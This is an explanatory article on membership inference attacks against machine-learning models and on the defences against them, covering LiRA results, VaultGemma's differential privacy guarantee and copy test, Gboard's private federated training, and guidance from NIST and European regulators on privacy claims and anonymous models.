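A low average attack success rate doesn't protect someone with an unusual record. For the most exposed image in Aerni and colleagues' tests, LiRA had a TPR of 99.9% at a 0.1% FPR. Even if that image had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being in the training data, LiRA would be right half the time when it flagged the image as a member, compared with 4% of the time for the attack in the base-rate table.

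Regularisation doesn't remove this problem. The LiRA re-examination repeated its CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times with different seeds, each time with 128 models trained on any given image and 128 trained without it. For 401 of the 50,000 images, there was at least one repetition in which LiRA flagged the image in at least half of the models trained on it and in none of the others. That is an average of at least 33 images per repetition.

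No image met this standard in all 12 repetitions, so chance partly determines which images are exposed. Overall, LiRA flagged 4,833 images at least once but only 367 in every repetition, although its ranking by vulnerability was much more stable. The researchers say this variation does not make any particular released model safe.

Attackers may also start with more information than a low base rate implies. A base rate of one in a thousand might fit someone who tries patients' names at random, but an insurer who knows that a man attended the hospital, and roughly when, might start with a 30% probability that his record is in the training data. A flag from the attack with a 4% TPR and a 0.1% FPR would then be right about 94% of the time.

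The insurer may also hold several of the man's notes. If the hospital trained on either all of them or none, and the attack's errors on different notes were independent, flags on two notes would multiply the odds by 1,600, raising a probability of one in a thousand to 62%. Errors on notes about the same patient are probably not independent, so the real increase would be smaller.

Finally, attacks improve after a developer releases a model, and nobody can recall weights that others have downloaded. At a 1% FPR, the attack in *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* identified 4.0% of the scientific papers from Pythia's training data, compared with 2.7% for an attack that uses only the loss. Both had an AUC of 0.57, so the AUC did not reflect the improvement. On posts from the forum Hacker News, the new attack did no better than the loss. In *Neural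 Breadcrumbs*, Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2026) look for signs of membership in a model's hidden states and attention patterns, which anyone with the weights can compute.

Attacks on fine-tuned models have improved faster. On GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, Ilić and colleagues' 2026 attack identified nearly four times as many members at a 1% false positive rate as the best earlier method they tested. A developer who had released such a model because earlier attacks seemed weak could no longer protect the people in its training data.

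## Where each kind of defence is used

Google has used differential privacy in VaultGemma, an open language model with about a billion weights, and in the small models that suggest words in Gboard, its phone keyboard. The guarantee covers short stretches of text in VaultGemma and users in Gboard. Google also uses heuristic defences, such as filtering personal information out of training data. Official guidance now addresses evidence for both kinds of defence.

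### VaultGemma's guarantee

When Google released VaultGemma in September 2025, it was the largest open model pretrained entirely with differential privacy. Google trained it on the same 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles as Gemma 2, an earlier model without a privacy guarantee. Sinha and colleagues report an ε of at most 2.0 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. These values limit the TPR of any attack on a single record to 7.4% at a 1% FPR. The Gaussian curve might give a lower limit, but Gomez and colleagues require a noise multiplier of at least 2 to use it, and Google's was 0.61.

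The privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. It also sampled some sources more often than others, so a document could appear up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. For a short document with seven copies, the group privacy bound gives an ε of 14, which guarantees almost no protection.

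According to Sinha and colleagues, if a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model's answers will be statistically similar to those of a model that never trained on that sequence. If many sequences contain the fact, the model can learn it. A rumour about a private person that a hundred websites have copied may therefore end up in the model. They add that it would be better to protect all of a user's data together where the developer knows which data belongs to which user, but this is rarely possible for a web crawl.

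The guarantee also excludes the tokenizer, which Google reused from its earlier models and had built without differential privacy. It doesn't cover anything developers add later, either. Google's model card, *vaultgemma-1b*, suggests fine-tuning the model on sensitive data from healthcare or finance, but protecting those records would require using differential privacy during fine-tuning too.

VaultGemma avoids the common mismatch of training on shuffled batches but calculating the privacy guarantee as if they were Poisson-sampled. Google first loaded the data in uniform batches, then switched to Poisson sampling, padding or trimming each batch to a fixed size. Padding took up less than 2% of a batch.

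### The copying test

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether VaultGemma copies its training text. They gave the model 50 tokens from each of roughly a million training samples and compared its next 50 tokens with the original. They found no exact copies and no approximate ones, in which up to 10% of the text could differ. Every Gemma model trained without differential privacy had copied some text, although newer versions copied less.

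For most texts, the proof is much stronger evidence than the test, although Google's model card calls the test result strong validation of the training method. The test found no copies in a million samples, but the training data contain nearly 13 billion sequences. Even if the million had been a simple random sample, the true rate could still be about three in a million, or 38,000 sequences.

If a passage occurs in only one sequence and the model would almost never write it without training on it, the guarantee limits the probability of copying to about δ. Summed over all the sequences, this allows at most about 1.4 such copies on average. The test is more informative about repeated passages, for which the guarantee is weak.

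Copying is a different risk from membership inference. Sinha and colleagues do not report a membership inference attack on VaultGemma, so the only evidence on that risk is the differential privacy proof.

### What VaultGemma gave up

The technical report compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a model of similar size trained without differential privacy, and with the largest version of GPT-2, from 2019. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and the approximate score for random guessing.

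| Benchmark | Guessing | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder science questions (ARC-C) | 25 | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
| Easier science questions (ARC-E) | 25 | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 25 | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 50 | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| Social situations (SIQA) | 33 | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not given |
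| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 50 | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0 | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. That is a fair summary of mixed results. VaultGemma beats GPT-2 on trivia, roughly ties on two benchmarks and loses on the other three. GPT-2's score on the harder science questions looks odd because it is higher than Gemma 3's, so the scores on that benchmark may not be comparable.

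The largest gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 is on trivia. We would expect this if the noise hides facts that occur in only a few sequences, and it fits Feldman's argument that models need to memorise rare cases. But Gemma 3 also has a newer architecture and training recipe, which may explain part of the gap. A model trained with VaultGemma's recipe but without clipping and noise would show more clearly how much privacy lowers scores, but Sinha and colleagues give no scores for such a model.

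### Trading computing power, data and noise

Google planned VaultGemma with scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from the resources used to train it. In their version for private training, McKenna and colleagues assume that the loss depends mainly on the number of weights, the number of steps and the noise-batch ratio, which is the σ/B in the earlier formula for the noise in the average gradient.

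A developer can then plan a training run as follows:

1. Fix the computing budget, the number of records and ε.
2. List the combinations of model size, batch size and number of steps that use up the computing budget.
3. Use a privacy accountant to find the noise-batch ratio for each combination.
4. Look up the predicted loss for each and choose the lowest.

The third step requires no training, so a developer can compare many plans with little compute. It also shows why increasing only one resource soon stops helping. A looser ε or more data barely lowers the noise when batches are small, and enlarging batches that are already very large achieves little without more data or a looser ε. McKenna and colleagues found that increasing the batch size together with either ε or the amount of data gave steady improvements.

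VaultGemma's batches had about 518,000 sequences, so its noise-batch ratio was about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. Google's 2,048 processors each handled four sequences at a time and accumulated 64 rounds of gradients before every update. Google also shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens to free computing power for larger batches.

The model processed about 53 trillion tokens over 100,000 steps, using each sequence about four times on average. That is roughly 53,000 tokens per weight, compared with the usual recommendation of 20 for ordinary training. By McKenna and colleagues' approximation, the run took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, three times their earlier estimate for a billion-parameter model.

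Poor planning wastes computation. McKenna and colleagues compared their best plans with three fixed ones, given $10^{19}$ operations and ten million records. One fixed plan, a BERT model with 335 million weights and batches of 1,295, resembled what ordinary scaling laws recommend and performed very badly at most values of ε. A well-planned run reached the same quality as the fixed plans with 5 to 100 times less computation.

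McKenna and colleagues derived their scaling laws from models that fill in masked words, but VaultGemma predicts the next token. Sinha and colleagues changed the method to estimate the best learning rate from seven training runs for each combination of model size and noise level. VaultGemma's final loss was within 1% of the prediction. The laws predict loss, but they don't predict how well a model will score on trivia questions.

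### Keyboard models that protect users

Gboard's models learn from what people type, so each record has an obvious owner. Google trains them by federated learning, in which the phones send model updates and the typed text stays on the phones. The system limits the size of each phone's update and adds noise to the sum of the updates.

The usual privacy accounting for DP-SGD requires random batches, but Google can't sample phones at random because a phone takes part only when it meets certain conditions. Google therefore uses DP-FTRL, which does not depend on random sampling. DP-FTRL coordinates the noise across training rounds so that much of it cancels, and the system limits how often each phone can contribute.

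By February 2024, every neural network that predicted the next word in Gboard had a differential privacy guarantee for users. Xu and Zhang count more than 30 such models in over 15 countries in *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024), with ε between 0.994 and 13.69 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. They call an ε of 10 reasonable and an ε of 1 strong.

These values correspond to very different levels of protection. DP-FTRL adds Gaussian noise without sampling, so the Gaussian curve should describe it well. By that curve, an attack with a 1% FPR has a TPR of at most about 1.6% against the strictest model and about 35% against the loosest.

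Google reached its strictest ε with the Portuguese model for Brazil by combining updates from more than 12,000 phones in each round, compared with the usual 6,500. Each phone could contribute at most twice in 2,000 rounds. Spain has fewer users, and its Spanish model had an ε of 8.9 in 2022. Better practices lowered this to 5.37, and an improved form of DP-FTRL then lowered it to 3.42 without more phones per round.

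In tests with real users, the private models performed either about as well as earlier ones without differential privacy or significantly better than the older non-neural systems they replaced. Private training is much easier for these models than for VaultGemma because they are small, Google pretrains them on public text, and millions of people contribute data. The results are only weak evidence about whether a hospital with a few thousand patients could do the same.

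*Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that by July 2025 Google had extended its differential privacy guarantee to all the Gboard language models it trains on user data. The keyboard's proofreading feature uses a larger model that would be hard to train on phones, so Google trains it on artificial messages and typing errors generated by a large model trained on public data. Small models with differential privacy help identify the examples that most resemble real typing, and Google gives those examples more weight in training. Google also uses software that detects personal information, so Gboard combines a formal guarantee with heuristic defences.

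Two projects from 2026 apply differential privacy to fine-tuning. In *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) presents the software library behind VaultGemma as a tool for companies to fine-tune Gemma models on their own data. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) fine-tunes a code-completion model on private code to tailor its suggestions to a user or project.

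### Filtering in the Gemma models

Google used the same filters for VaultGemma as for Gemma 2. They remove "certain personal information and other sensitive data". In a model without differential privacy, such filters protect only the information they remove. Google also tries to reduce the risk that its models recite training text.

Sinha and colleagues attribute the decline in copying across the ordinary Gemma models to changes in architecture and training recipe. The decline is progress on a measured risk, but no theorem limits what a different test might find. VaultGemma uses the older Gemma 2 recipe and still had no detectable copying, which is good evidence that private training, rather than the newer recipe, made the difference.

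### NIST's guidance on claims of differential privacy

In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the final version of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025), which is meant to help practitioners judge differentially private software. It organises the factors to consider into a pyramid and describes "privacy hazards", common pitfalls in implementing the mathematics. Calculating the privacy guarantee as if batches were drawn by Poisson sampling, when the software actually uses shuffled batches, is a mistake of this kind.

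NIST gives the example of a vendor who promises that its software makes it impossible to re-identify anyone in a database. Even a correct proof of differential privacy doesn't support a promise that broad. A buyer needs to know the ε, the δ and the privacy unit, and whether the software does what the proof assumes. According to NIST (2025), its guidance covers promises "made (and not made)" and includes machine learning. The guidance starts from a claimed mathematical guarantee, so it offers no equivalent way to certify a purely heuristic defence.

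### When European regulators may treat a model as anonymous

The GDPR, Europe's data protection law, does not apply to anonymous information, so developers have a strong incentive to argue that a model trained on personal data is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, addressed such arguments in December 2024. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* rejects the idea that every trained model is anonymous and tells regulators to judge each case separately.

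A model qualifies only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it, or obtaining them through queries, is "insignificant" for every person in the training data, by any means someone is reasonably likely to use. A low average attack success rate over a dataset is therefore not enough to show that a model qualifies, because exposing one patient could disqualify it.

The EDPB suggests that regulators look at both theory and tests. It lists differential privacy among the design choices that may reduce the risk, along with regularisation to reduce overfitting. It also lists tests against membership inference and other attacks, but warns that passing them "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks". Ideally, the developer's records should cover the model's theoretical resistance, the test results, and who ran the tests and how.

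Neither kind of evidence is required or decisive. A developer could persuade a regulator with a heuristic defence, or fail to with a proof if, for example, ε is very large or the privacy unit is much smaller than a person's data. The opinion sets no acceptable value of ε, but it allows regulators to expect different levels of testing for a public model and for one that only employees can use.

In July 2026 the EDPB issued newer draft guidance. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that the final version is meant to replace a 2014 opinion that the EDPB had used for its advice about AI models. The public could comment until 30 October, according to Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Anonymous Data, Web Scraping and Blockchain*.

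The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) set three criteria for anonymous data. Nobody should be able to isolate one person's record, link the data to other information about that person, or draw a specific and meaningful inference about them. Data that fails one criterion needs further analysis but is not automatically rejected. Membership inference falls under the third criterion. In the EDPB's example, someone works out from supposedly anonymous data that Alex was in the original dataset, and therefore belongs to a rowing club.

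One of the suggested checks closely resembles the idea behind differential privacy. The developer produces two versions of the data or model, one with a person's records and one without. If an inference about the person works equally well with both, it comes from knowledge of the wider population and doesn't count against anonymity. A bank may therefore use anonymised loan records to predict that a new applicant will default. If an inference works only with the version that includes the person's records, it depends on those records.

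Differential privacy limits this difference for every record and every possible inference. The EDPB's check covers one inference about one person and gives no figure for an acceptable difference. For a language model, the result might also depend on the random seed, so a developer might need many models of each kind.

The draft also distinguishes confident attacks from lucky ones. Suppose an attacker infers the salary of every employee at a company but gets only one right. The EDPB counts this as a successful attack only if the attacker can tell which one is right. Researchers make a similar distinction when they report the TPR at a low FPR instead of the average accuracy.

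Developers may consider who can obtain the data and what those people know, so they could argue that no realistic attacker knows most of the training set. But the EDPB advises them to leave a safety margin, since a later leak could give attackers that knowledge. It also cautions against assuming that nobody will want to attack. It expects AI agents to make attacks cheaper, which weakens Jebreel and colleagues' argument that LiRA is too expensive to be a realistic threat.

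If a new attack makes identification reasonably likely, data that were anonymous become personal data again, and the developer is accountable for any further processing. A developer who relies on a heuristic defence therefore has to keep checking it against new attacks, even after others have downloaded the weights. A correct proof of differential privacy with a small ε still holds when new attacks appear.
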